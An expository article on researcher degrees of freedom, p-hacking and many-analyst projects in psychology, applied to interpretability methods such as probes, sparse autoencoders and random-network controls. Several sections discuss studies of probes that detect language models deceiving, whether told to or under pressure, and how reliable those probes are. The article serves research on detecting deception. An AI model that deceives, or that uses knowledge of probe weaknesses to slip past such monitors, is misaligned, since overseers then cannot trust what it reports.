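# Researcher degrees of freedom, preregistration and reporting checklists in interpretability

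## Researcher degrees of freedom and the replication crisis

Researcher degrees of freedom are the choices in collecting, analysing and reporting data that a researcher could defensibly have made differently, such as how many observations to gather, which outliers to drop, and which of several measures to treat as the outcome. The term comes from psychology, where methodologists came to see these choices as a main cause of the replication crisis. The crisis was the discovery during the 2010s that many published findings did not reappear when other scientists repeated the studies.

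Interpretability, the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what happens inside neural networks, gives researchers similar freedom. They choose the inputs, the part of the network to examine, the method, the settings and the measure of success, and different choices can lead to different explanations of the same network. Psychologists have studied the consequences of this freedom for longer, and the basic concepts come from their work.

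### False positives

Much of psychology relies on significance tests. The researcher takes a null hypothesis, usually that there is no effect, and computes a p-value, the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis were true. By convention, a p-value of 0.05 or less counts as statistically significant. When no effect exists, a significant result is a false positive, and the convention should limit these to one test in twenty.

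That limit applies to a single test. If a researcher runs k independent tests of effects that do not exist, each has a 0.95 probability of avoiding a false positive, so the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^k. This is 23% for five tests and 64% for twenty. The textbook remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of twenty tests would need a p-value of 0.0025 or less.

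Tests on the same data are rarely independent, so the formula overstates the inflation in most real studies. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, therefore estimated the inflation by simulation, using four freedoms that psychologists routinely exercise. They drew 20 random numbers for each experimental group from the same normal distribution, so no real effect existed. They analysed each of 15,000 such samples in several ways and counted how often at least one analysis was significant at the 5% level.

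| What the researcher is free to do | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Test either of two related outcome measures, or their average | 9.5% |
| Add 10 observations per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| Control for gender or not, or test its interaction with the treatment | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and report any pair, or the trend across all three | 12.6% |
| Outcome measures and extra observations together | 14.4% |
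| The same two, plus gender | 30.9% |
| All four | 60.7% |

A researcher who combines all four freedoms, each of which looks small on its own, has a 60.7% chance of finding an effect in noise, and a 21.5% chance even at the stricter threshold of 0.01. These rates assume someone who tries every combination and reports any success, so they show what the rules allowed rather than how often psychologists were wrong. Checking the data repeatedly raises the false positive rate even without the other freedoms. A researcher who begins with 10 observations per group, tests again after adding one to each group, and stops at a significant result or at 50 per group gets a false positive 22% of the time. Simmons and colleagues cite a survey in which about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted to deciding when to stop collecting data by looking at interim results.

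They also ran a real experiment that reached an impossible conclusion. Twenty undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track, then gave their birth dates and their fathers' ages. After adjustment for father's age, the Beatles group was nearly a year and a half younger than the other group (20.1 years against 21.5, p = 0.040). This account is accurate, but it leaves out that 34 students took part, that some of them heard a third song, "Hot Potato", and that the students answered ten other questions. The researchers had also checked for significance after roughly every ten participants, with no rule for when to stop. Without the adjustment for father's age, the p-value was 0.33.

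Psychologists use the term p-hacking for trying several analyses until one gives the wanted result, then reporting that one. In a related practice, hypothesising after the results are known (HARKing), a researcher finds a pattern, devises a hypothesis to fit it and presents that hypothesis as the one under test. The textbook chapter *Preregistration* describes how the two can reinforce each other. For example, a researcher who thinks up a reason why a treatment should work in men but not in women then has a justification for analysing men separately.

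Neither practice requires dishonesty. Simmons and colleagues looked through about 30 articles in one journal to see how psychologists discard implausible reaction times. Some researchers dropped responses faster than 100 milliseconds, while others set the limit at 150, 200 or 300. The cut-off for slow responses ranged from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds. None of these rules is wrong, so researchers can easily justify any of them, including the one that happens to give the result they want. The options also multiply, so five decisions with five defensible options each give 5^5, or 3,125, different analyses of one dataset.

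### When there was only one analysis

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that researcher degrees of freedom can undermine a p-value even when the researcher ran a single test, on a hypothesis that came from earlier work. Write y for the data and φ for all the choices about exclusions, coding, control variables and comparisons. If the researcher fixes φ before seeing the data, the test is T(y; φ), and its p-value has its usual meaning. In p-hacking, the researcher computes T(y; φ) for many values of φ and reports the best result. Gelman and Loken are concerned with T(y; φ(y)), where the researcher runs one test but would have made different choices had the data been different. They use "forking paths" to mean the branching set of analyses that a study could have followed, including those that would have been run only if the data had been different.

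Analyses that a researcher didn't run, but would have run on different data, can raise the false-positive rate. Suppose a treatment does nothing, and a researcher looks at the difference between treated and untreated people among men and among women, then tests only the group where the difference stands out more. The researcher runs one test, but it comes out significant at the 5% level whenever either group's test would have, so the false-positive rate is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, the same as if the researcher had tested both. This happens because a p-value depends on all the datasets that chance could have produced, and in half of those the researcher would have tested the other group.

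Gelman and Loken's fullest example is a study by the psychologists Beall and Tracy, who reported that women at peak fertility were three times as likely as other women to wear red or pink. Beall and Tracy told critics that they had set out to test one specific hypothesis, which they had documented in an earlier article. Gelman and Loken accept this but reply that one scientific hypothesis corresponds to many statistical ones. A difference in red alone, or in pink alone, would have fit the theory equally well. Beall and Tracy counted days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle as fertile and compared them with all other days. Another team, publishing on a similar theme in the same journal in the same year, compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and excluded the rest. Whichever analysis a researcher chooses can seem like the only sensible one, given the data in hand.

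A p-value is a claim about hypothetical data, so its validity depends on what the researchers would have done with data they never had. Gelman and Loken concede that criticizing a study on this basis can seem paradoxical, but they attribute the paradox to the p-value. They are more sympathetic to researchers who readily say that their analysis followed the data, because a paper should report what its authors found, but those researchers have to give up the p-value as evidence. A Bonferroni correction doesn't solve the problem, since nobody can count the tests that other data would have prompted. Simmons and colleagues rejected that correction on similar grounds, because with so many ambiguous choices it is unclear which ones contributed to a finding.

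Much of this depends on the distinction between exploratory and confirmatory research. In exploratory research, researchers look for hypotheses and make decisions after seeing the data. In confirmatory research, they set both the hypothesis and the rules for testing it in advance. A study can contain both, and science needs both, since a plan fixed beforehand is a poor way to notice something unexpected. The damage comes from reporting exploratory results with the confidence that only a confirmatory test justifies.

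Gelman and Loken say that forking paths do the most harm where effects and samples are small and measurements are noisy. They would not expect a huge problem with large effects, large samples and precise measurement, so these conditions matter when applying their argument to other fields.

### Replications and many-analyst projects

*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) tested published findings by repeating 100 studies from the 2008 issues of three psychology journals. To limit cherry-picking, its 270 authors chose from small batches of articles, and they usually repeated the last experiment in each article. They obtained the original materials where they could, asked the original authors to review the plan, and registered it publicly before running the replication.

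Of 97 effects that the original studies reported as positive, 35 (36%) were significant in the same direction when replicated. The average effect size, expressed as a correlation coefficient, fell from 0.403 to 0.197. The replications had, on average, a 92% chance of detecting an effect of the published size (their statistical power), so about 89 of the 97 should have succeeded if all the effects had been real and that large. Effects in cognitive psychology replicated more often (21 of 42) than those in social psychology (14 of 55).

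A failed replication does not prove the original false. The second study may have missed a real effect or differed from the first in an important way. The project also could not separate the effects of researcher degrees of freedom from those of publication bias, the preference of journals for positive results, which inflates published effects even when every analysis is honest. The success rate also depends on how replication is measured. The replicating teams judged that 39% of the effects had replicated, while 47% of the original effect sizes fell inside the replication's 95% confidence interval.

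More recent replication rates for the social and behavioural sciences as a whole are somewhat higher and depend just as much on how success is defined. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) applied thirteen measures of success and got rates from 28.6% to 74.8%, with a median of 49.3%. By the usual criterion of a significant result in the original pattern, 151 of 274 claims (55.1%) replicated.

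Many-analyst projects change only who analyses the data, whereas a replication changes many things at once, including the participants, the laboratory and the date. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same records, covering 2,053 players and 3,147 referees, and asked whether football referees give more red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. The teams commented on one another's methods before learning one another's results, and could then revise their own analyses.

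The 29 teams' final estimates, as odds ratios (1 means no difference, 2 means double the odds of a red card), ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a significant positive effect and nine did not. The teams used 21 different sets of control variables. Neither the analysts' expertise, their prior beliefs, nor their peers' ratings of the analyses readily explained why the results differed.

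The full range overstates the disagreement. The estimate of 2.93 had a confidence interval from 0.11 to 78.66, and 24 of the 29 estimates lay between 1.02 and 1.48. Some of the spread came from a loosely worded question. Three teams controlled only for the number of games, so they compared dark-skinned and light-skinned players overall, while teams that adjusted for playing position compared players in the same role. Both comparisons fit the question but estimate different quantities, and a more precise question would have ruled one out.

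Brain imaging resembles interpretability more closely, because researchers start with many internal measurements and try to infer what some part of the system does. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams the functional magnetic resonance imaging scans of 108 people who had performed a task about risky decisions. These scans track brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Each team had up to 100 days to give a yes-or-no answer to each of nine hypotheses about activity in particular brain regions.

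No two teams used the same procedure. One hypothesis got a yes from 84.3% of teams, three others got a yes from only 5.7% each, and the remaining five got between 21.4% and 37.1%. On average, 20% of teams disagreed with the majority, and the maximum possible on a yes-or-no question is 50%. Many teams gave opposite final answers even though their intermediate maps of brain activity agreed closely. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues then pooled the maps statistically and found support for four of the hypotheses, although a majority of teams had said yes to only one of those four.

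Differences between teams' results are hard to explain. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau and colleagues (2022) collected 89 conclusions from 71 teams: 54 rejected the hypothesis, 23 supported it, and 12 were that the data could not test it. Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) point out in *ForkSCOPE* that the factors the project could identify explained 2.6% of the variance in results and left 95.2% unexplained. Teams agreed more in *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*, a project on a brain-imaging method that uses near-infrared light. At least 80% of its 38 groups agreed on five of seven hypotheses in one dataset.

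These many-analyst projects reveal a problem distinct from p-hacking, in which a researcher selects among results. Most of the variation in these projects is between people who each chose an analysis they thought was sound. If all 70 imaging teams had fixed their procedures in advance, none could have selected a favourable result, but they could still have disagreed. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues therefore expect preregistration to reduce researcher degrees of freedom but not to prevent this variability. A larger sample would not have prevented it either, because more data reduce the noise within each analysis but not the differences between analyses.

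### The vocabulary of interpretability

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which does simple arithmetic on numbers from the layers before it. The intermediate numbers are called activations. In a language model, each layer computes a vector, or list, of hundreds or thousands of activations for each fragment of text. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these vectors represent and which ones affect the output.

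A researcher might study a language model that reads film reviews and classifies each as positive or negative. They could collect one layer's activations for a few hundred reviews and train a small classifier, called a probe, to identify the positive reviews from those activations alone. If the probe succeeds, the layer contains information about sentiment, though the model may not use it.

The researcher could instead train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. A feature is one direction or unit in the activations that is supposed to stand for a concept. If the reviews that activate a feature most strongly are all complaints, the researcher may label the feature "negative opinion".

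To test whether the model relies on that feature, the researcher has to intervene on it. In an ablation, the researcher removes the feature's activation, for instance by setting it to zero, and checks whether the model's verdicts change. Activation patching instead replaces it with the activation from another review. In steering, the researcher adds the feature to the activations while the model is writing and checks whether the text becomes more hostile.

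Researchers who propose a circuit make a larger claim, that a subset of the model's components and connections together carries out the behaviour, here judging reviews. They usually check this by disabling everything outside the circuit and measuring how closely what remains reproduces the full model's verdicts, a property called faithfulness.

Such methods can return a finding where there is nothing to find. The position paper *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 demonstration in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people, and a standard analysis without correction for multiple tests appeared to show brain activity. The paper describes a similar test on BERT, an early language model from Google, with random weights instead of trained ones. When the model was given 300 sentences from film reviews, some of the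 main directions of variation in its layers correlated with sentiment at the 5% significance level. A probe on the same activations predicted sentiment with better than trivial accuracy.

The correlations arise from running multiple tests, and according to the paper, correcting for this should remove them. The probe succeeds for a different reason. Random weights scramble the words of a review without erasing them, so a classifier can still detect traces of words like "dreadful" or "superb". Its above-chance accuracy is real, but it is not evidence that the network learned anything about sentiment from training. Comparing the trained network with a random one would expose this mistake. The demonstration shows that an ordinary procedure can produce such a result, but not how many published findings have the same flaw.

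Trying many versions of an experiment is also easier with models than with people, because another run takes seconds and costs pennies, while a psychologist has to recruit another group. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates towards it, under 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other choices. Depending on the combination, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. These tests measured behaviour rather than internal workings, but interpretability experiments are similarly quick and cheap to repeat.

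Scientists in other fields have developed three tools against these problems. In a multiverse analysis, researchers run all the defensible combinations of analysis choices, or a planned set of them, and report the results of every one they run. A preregistration is a dated record of hypotheses, methods and decision rules that researchers make before they collect or see the data. A reporting checklist is a fixed list of questions that authors answer about what their paper discloses.

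## The choices in an interpretability study and how selection produces false findings

Two interpretability studies from 2026 describe their choices in enough detail to follow from start to finish. In one, the researchers trained probes to detect deception, and in the other they interpreted features from a sparse autoencoder.

### Two studies from start to finish

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave a language model pairs of instructions, one to pretend to be honest and one to pretend to be deceptive. After each instruction they inserted the same factual statement, as if the model had written it. They then trained a probe to predict from the activations which instruction the model had received. They discarded the activations for the statement's last few tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) so that the probe could not rely on whether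 the statement turned out to be true. They tested the probe on ten datasets of honest and deceptive responses that the model had written itself.

In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied why small chat models use such a narrow vocabulary when asked about their interests. They collected 4,000 answers from one model, half to open questions such as "what fascinates you?" and half to practical requests, such as for recipes. They picked eight words typical of the answers to open questions, then ranked an SAE's features by how much more active they were in answers containing those words. They labelled the high-ranking features using the passages that activated them most, and tested the labels by steering.

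| Choice | Deception probes | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 57 pairs of instructions, 12 sets of facts | 20 open questions, 20 practical requests |
| Labels | Which instruction the model received | Whether the answer has one of eight typical words |
| Model | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 1.7B |
| Layer | 20, 25 or 31 | 20 |
| Token position | Five rules, such as the first 5 tokens or all but the last 5 | Average over the whole answer |
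| Training settings | Strength of the penalty on large weights | Ready-made SAE with 32,000 features, trained on the model's base version |
| Result shown | Best probe overall, or best for each test dataset | Four of the 50 top-ranked features |
| Explanation | The kind of deception named in the instructions | Label based on the most activating passages |
| Baseline | Probe with the default instructions | A random feature and random directions |
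| Metric | Ranking of deceptive above honest responses | Rate of typical phrases, plus tests of coherence |
| Threshold | Not needed for this metric | Typical words occur in at least 25% of answers to open questions and at most 0.2% of the others |

For the probes, 57 pairs of instructions, 12 sets of facts, 3 layers and 5 token rules give 10,260 specifications, and testing each on ten datasets gives 102,600 possible scores. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen fixed most of their settings, but they had plausible alternatives. Using either eight or ten typical words, with three layers, two SAEs, two ways of averaging over tokens, two ranking formulas, four steering strengths and two tests of coherence, would give 384 specifications. Choosing which of the 50 top-ranked features to show would raise that to 19,200 possible results.

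### Which choices change the result

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different combinations of settings to find out which choices mattered. They scored each probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random deceptive response above a random honest one. The choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in scores, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the set of facts and 0.6% for the choice of tokens. On a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%.

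These shares depend on the options the team tried, and the layer can matter far more in other studies. In one experiment, *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) trained a probe on prompts that told a model to deceive, then tested it on responses in which the model deceived without being told to. The probe's accuracy was 50.0% at layers 20 and 25, 63.8% at layer 30 and 87.3% at layer 35. A researcher who stopped at layer 25 would have concluded that the probe does not transfer to spontaneous deception. When the training and test data both contained instructed deception, a probe on the responses was perfect at all five layers tested, so this easier test would not have revealed that the layer matters.

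The rule for choosing which probe to report also changes the finding. With the default instructions, the average AUC over the ten test datasets was 0.689. Natarajan and colleagues used 150 held-out responses to choose the best single probe, which averaged 0.721, a gain of 0.032. When they instead picked the best instructions for each dataset after seeing the results, the average was 0.797, a gain of 0.108 over the default. They present this last result as a ceiling, not as expected performance. Some of the extra gain is probably real, because different kinds of deception may need different probes, and on synthetic data the probes that matched a known kind of deception often beat the default. But some of it also comes from luck in picking the best of about two dozen probes, and the after-the-fact comparison can't show how much.

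A weak baseline can also make a gain look larger. The biggest improvement was on a dataset of lies told under pressure, where the AUC rose from 0.374 to 0.697. The default probe did worse than chance there, and reversing its scores would have raised its AUC to 0.626. Most of the apparent gain therefore comes from the default probe's scores running in the wrong direction, although nobody could have known to reverse them without labelled examples.

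In the feature study, the passages that most activated one feature suggested the label "AI self-disclaimer", meaning a statement by the model that it is only an AI. Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained such a disclaimer. At the strongest positive setting none did, and at half that strength the model sometimes adopted the voice of a contemplative philosopher instead. The label describes what the feature does at one strength but not at others. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen later screened all 50 top-ranked features, using rules fixed in advance, and found no other coherent switch like this one. They attribute this to the model's text becoming incoherent at the strengths that would change its style. Whatever the reason, reporting only the self-disclaimer feature would give readers a poor idea of the other 49.

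The choice of coherence metric also mattered. The usual automatic checks for loops and abnormal answer length detected no breakdown in some conditions where the model's vocabulary was only a third as varied as normal. A researcher who relied on those checks would have counted damaged text as successful steering.

The ranking rule determines which features a researcher examines. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) ranked 16,384 features from one layer of Gemma 2 9B in two ways: by how closely each aligned with a probe for truth, and by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to it. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists. Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both flipped the model's answer for 13% of statements. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped it for about 6%, and removing random features flipped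 it for 1%. The features most closely aligned with a probe are therefore a poor guide to the ones that affect the model's answer.

### The best of many useless probes

Selection alone can make a useless probe look accurate. Suppose a researcher trains a probe at each of 5 token positions in each of 32 layers, and none of these 160 probes detects anything. The researcher scores each one on 200 test items, half of them positive. Each accuracy then varies around 50% with a standard deviation of √(0.25/200), or 3.5 percentage points. The largest of 160 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, so the best probe will score about 59%. A single useless probe gets 119 or more of 200 items right about 0.4% of the time, so a reader who knew only about the best probe would reasonably conclude that it works.

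In practice, each layer of a language model adds to the output of the layer before, so probes on neighbouring layers receive similar activations and tend to get the same items right. If every pair of probes has correlation ρ, the best probe's expected lead is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be if the probes were independent. The best probe then scores about 57% on average when ρ is 0.5 and 54% when it is 0.8.

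Correlated errors create another problem, because they can make many useless probes score above chance together. With ρ at 0.8, the average accuracy of all 160 useless probes exceeds 53% in about one study in six. A smooth curve that stays above chance across many layers may therefore reflect one lucky set of test items rather than repeated confirmation.

A larger test set shrinks both effects. With 20,000 items instead of 200, the best of the 160 independent probes would reach only 50.9%.

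Testing many SAE features can also produce false findings. Suppose a researcher labels each text by tossing a coin, then tests whether each of 16,384 features is more active in one group than in the other. At a threshold of p = 0.001, about 16 features will pass on average. Correlation between features doesn't lower this average, but it makes the number vary more from one study to the next. A Bonferroni correction that keeps the chance of any false positive to at most 5% would lower the threshold to about 0.000003.

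Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used a method that accounts for correlation. They shuffled the answers between groups 200 times and, after each shuffle, recorded the largest difference across all features. A real difference should exceed nearly all of these maxima.

Without such a correction, the researcher would then read the passages that most strongly activate the 16 features. Many SAE features respond to something recognisable, such as a word or a type of punctuation, whether or not it is related to the label. The researcher could therefore give some of the 16 sensible names and invent a reason why each would be related to the coin tosses.

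Testing the selected result on fresh data reveals this kind of luck. The selected probe's accuracy would fall to about 50%. If the researcher tested the 16 features on new texts with new coin tosses, the expected number to pass the same threshold again would be 0.016.

A fresh test set will not expose a flaw it shares with the original data. If all the deceptive examples in both sets are role-play, a probe that detects role-play rather than deception will pass both tests. Natarajan and colleagues describe earlier deception probes that often flagged fiction and role-play as deceptive, possibly because they were distinguishing creative writing from factual recall.

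Testing on fresh data also doesn't correct for the choice of metric. If a researcher tried five metrics and kept the one that gave the best result, a new test set gives an unbiased estimate for that metric but no information about the other four. Fresh data don't reveal unreported failures either. A probe that works on one concept may be a real success, but readers will judge the method differently if they learn that it failed on nine others.

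To check their result on held-out data, Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of their statements and tested the effect of removing them on the other half. Removing the features that ranked highly on both lists flipped 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for features that ranked highly only on the probe's list and 1.0% for random features. This ordering therefore did not come from choosing and testing features on the same statements. But both halves used the same twelve sets of facts and the same instruction to deceive, so the check can't show whether the result extends to other kinds of deception.

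### Random networks as a control

A different check compares the trained network with random ones, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns it into a formal test. The researcher applies the method to the trained network and records a score T, such as a probe's accuracy. They then apply it to B copies of the network with new random weights. The p-value is (1 + the number of random copies that score at least T) / (B + 1). If no random copy scores that high, 20 copies give a p-value below 0.05, and 100 give one below 0.01.

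The paper applies the test to three kinds of probe, using 100 random copies each time. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer of the trained BERT model, but they did not differ significantly from probes on random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech were significantly better than probes on random copies only in BERT's middle layers. The other layers may still contain grammatical information, because much of it is already present in the embeddings (the numbers that represent each word on entry) and survives a pass through random layers.

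The third experiment predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Here the random copies kept the trained embeddings, so the comparison isolated what the later layers add. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. By the final layers, this fell to about 38% in the random copies, and the trained model did significantly better than they did. The finding therefore holds in a narrower form, which is that the model's layers improve on location information already present in its embeddings.

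A researcher can also randomise only one block of layers, rotate the activations at random, shuffle the labels, or use a checkpoint from early in training. Each comparison rules out a different alternative explanation. Several need at most one pass of the data through the network, and none requires retraining the model.

Comparing a trained network with random ones exposes findings that the architecture or the input would produce anyway, but it can't distinguish between explanations that all fit the trained network. The paper gives an example in which a network copies its input to two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces the output perfectly, and so does a circuit with only B. Testing more inputs or preferring smaller circuits doesn't show which circuit is right, but intervening on the components can. If the researcher sets A to 1 when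 the input is 0, the output changes, which rules out the circuit with only B. Doing the same to B rules out the circuit with only A, which leaves the circuit with both.

Random controls have also changed how researchers can interpret scores for SAE features. An SAE has too many features for people to read, so researchers often use one language model to write an explanation of each feature and another to score it. In a common scoring task called fuzzing, the scorer reads the explanation and some passages with marked tokens, then judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights.

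In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, though the two were easier to tell apart in smaller models. A control that replaced each occurrence of a word with fresh noise at the network's input scored near chance, so the scoring method could detect a total lack of structure.

However, features in later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range of words, while those in random networks mostly responded to one or a few. These narrow features may explain the similar scores, because "this feature responds to the word *river*" can be an accurate explanation even if the feature did not come from training. A high score shows that the explanation fits the feature's activity, but not that the model learned the feature or uses it.

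### Features that depend on the random seed

An SAE's weights start at random values set by a number called the seed. Researchers have no scientific reason to prefer one seed to another, so a finding about the model should not depend on which seed they used. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on the same part of the language model Llama 3 8B with different seeds, shared only 30% of their features.

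Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often individual features reappear across SAEs. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and the same training data in the same order. They counted a feature as present in another SAE if that SAE had a feature pointing in nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). By this measure, 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The rest fell in between. These figures depend on the cut-offs, and fewer features would count as stable under a stricter definition of a match.

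As the team increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell, then levelled off at about 8%. The type of SAE made more difference. The main experiment used a TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of the most active features and sets the rest to zero. In an older design, which penalises the total amount of activity, less than 1% of features were unstable, but it reproduced the activations less accurately. A researcher who chooses the more accurate design therefore gets features that depend more on the seed.

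Unstable features still carry some information. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features from one seed span much the same region of activation space as those from another, so the SAEs may be dividing up the same information in different ways. Removing unstable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the team removed four times as many unstable features. When the team trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, stable features largely disappeared, although the explanation scores could still be high. Checking whether features recur across seeds can therefore help researchers find a problem that they would miss by looking only at explanation scores.

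The features at the very top of an importance ranking can be the least stable across training seeds. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) ranked SAE features by how much removing each one worsened the model's predictions. In GPT-2, about 47 of the top 50 had no match in an SAE trained with another seed, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

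Delisle and Tan trace this instability to a few extremely large activations, which make most of the variation in a layer lie along a single direction. An SAE can reconstruct that direction from many different combinations of features, and different seeds produce different combinations. Those features make up only about 1% of the SAE, which may be why removing random samples of stable and unstable features would barely reveal them. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and restored it afterwards, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 features recurred in the affected models. Two Gemma models barely had the problem even without this change, with 87% and 92% recurring.

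Researchers who trace circuits or look for a striking example often start from the top of such a ranking. In an affected model, they would mostly choose features that another seed would not have produced. The remedy is to train a second SAE with a different seed and look for the feature there before writing about it.

### Scores that reflect the test

Researchers also use explanation scores to argue that one type of SAE is easier to interpret than another. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested whether the scores are stable enough to support such claims. For two language models, they varied the body of text, the random draw of example passages, the model that writes the explanations and the wording of those explanations. Together these choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the type of SAE did on all four metrics. In one case,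 the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variation and the type of SAE for less than 7%.

Average scores hid much of this instability because they usually changed little between conditions, even as individual features moved up and down the ranking. On three of the four metrics, the ten best features in one random draw overlapped with the ten best in another no more than chance would predict. When a researcher displays the ten most interpretable features, those features may therefore have ranked highest by chance.

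The choice of metric could also create or remove a difference between SAEs. One pair of designs differed by 0.44 standard deviations on one metric and by 0.01 on another. Rewording an explanation, by contrast, changed little on most metrics. Some of the variation between bodies of text may be real, because a feature for computer code should look different on Wikipedia.

Varying the settings can't reveal a flaw that every setting shares. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, looked for such a flaw in the fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for SAE features. In passages where the feature is active, the software that built these tests marked only tokens with at least 30% of the passage's highest activation. In passages where the feature is inactive, it marked as many random tokens as an active passage has tokens with any activation. That number is larger,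 so inactive passages had 3.6 marks on average and active ones 1.9.

A rule that only counts marks can exploit this. Given the number of marks that inactive passages carry, it classified 96.9% of passages correctly, averaged over the two types, without using the explanations. Language models that were given the explanations scored 83.8%. Chen then tried a version of the rule that infers that number from the marks. In a preregistered test on 500 new features, it scored 90.2%, compared with 84.4% for the language models.

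Other tests had similar shortcuts. In most of Neuronpedia's stored passages with an active feature, the activation peaks on the middle token, because the software cuts each passage around its peak. Always predicting a peak in the middle gave a correlation of 0.73 with the true activations. In data that OpenAI released for scoring explanations of neurons, the most activating passages come first in the file. Predicting high activity in the first five passages gave a correlation of 0.23, while GPT-4's predictions from the explanations reached 0.16. GPT-4's input did not include the order of the file, so its predictions could not have used that shortcut.

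The scorers may not have used the shortcut in the data. When Chen rebuilt the fuzzing tests so that both types of passage had the same pattern of marks, the counting rule fell to chance, but the score of Llama 3.1 70B, one of the original language models, barely changed. Chen also found no evidence that the shortcuts had changed which features ranked highest, although the test for this was weak and missed a shortcut that Chen had planted in real data. The published rankings may therefore be right, but a score of 84% is weak evidence of an explanation's quality when counting marks gives 97%.

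Chen recommends reporting the language model's score beside the best score a rule can get without the explanation. Another check is to give the scorer a different feature's explanation. On passages cut at random points, the correlation between one scoring model's predictions and the true activations was 0.33 when the model was given the right explanation and 0.01 when it was given a wrong one, so it was using the explanation.

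### Where the comparison with psychology holds

The "forking paths" that Gelman and Loken described in psychology, where researchers' analysis choices depend on the data they see, also arise in interpretability. For example, a researcher who reads a feature's top-activating passages before choosing test prompts would have chosen different prompts for another feature.

Interpretability experiments are far easier to rerun than psychology experiments, so Natarajan and colleagues could train 2,000 probes and Gerasimov and colleagues could train 96 SAEs. Researchers can therefore search more easily for a flattering result, but they can also feasibly run the alternatives and report all of them.

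Data are usually plentiful as well. A researcher can often run thousands more texts through a model, which makes the sampling luck behind the 59% probe largely avoidable. However, examples of rare behaviour such as deception are harder to collect and label, and running more texts through one model does not show that a finding holds for others.

Interpretability researchers can also intervene in ways that psychologists can't. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that neural networks allow a degree of access and control that is impossible in biological systems. A researcher can remove a feature and rerun the same input to see what changes, or build a random network as a control equivalent to the dead salmon. Removing a feature can show that it affects the output, which a correlation can't. Interventions also bring more choices,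 including how strongly to steer and what to put in place of a removed activation, and the circuits that researchers report can change with such choices.

Interpretability researchers rarely report p-values. They more often report an accuracy, an AUC or a faithfulness score, often with no estimate of uncertainty. Selection therefore tends to inflate the score rather than the share of tests with p < 0.05. This inflation is harder to correct, because a Bonferroni correction requires a p-value and the number of tests, and a paper that reports only its best probe's accuracy provides neither.

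## How far circuit findings move when data or method change

A circuit is a list of connections, so researchers can compare two circuits for the same behaviour edge by edge. They have therefore measured the effects of changing the data or method more thoroughly for circuits than for most other interpretability results. These changes often alter the circuit substantially, although two different lists of connections can still do the same computation.

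### From prompts to a circuit

Most of this work concerns transformers, the networks behind current language models. Researchers treat a transformer as a graph whose nodes are attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which process each token separately. An edge runs from one node to a later node that takes its output as input. GPT-2 small, an early language model that researchers often use for such tests, has 32,491 edges.

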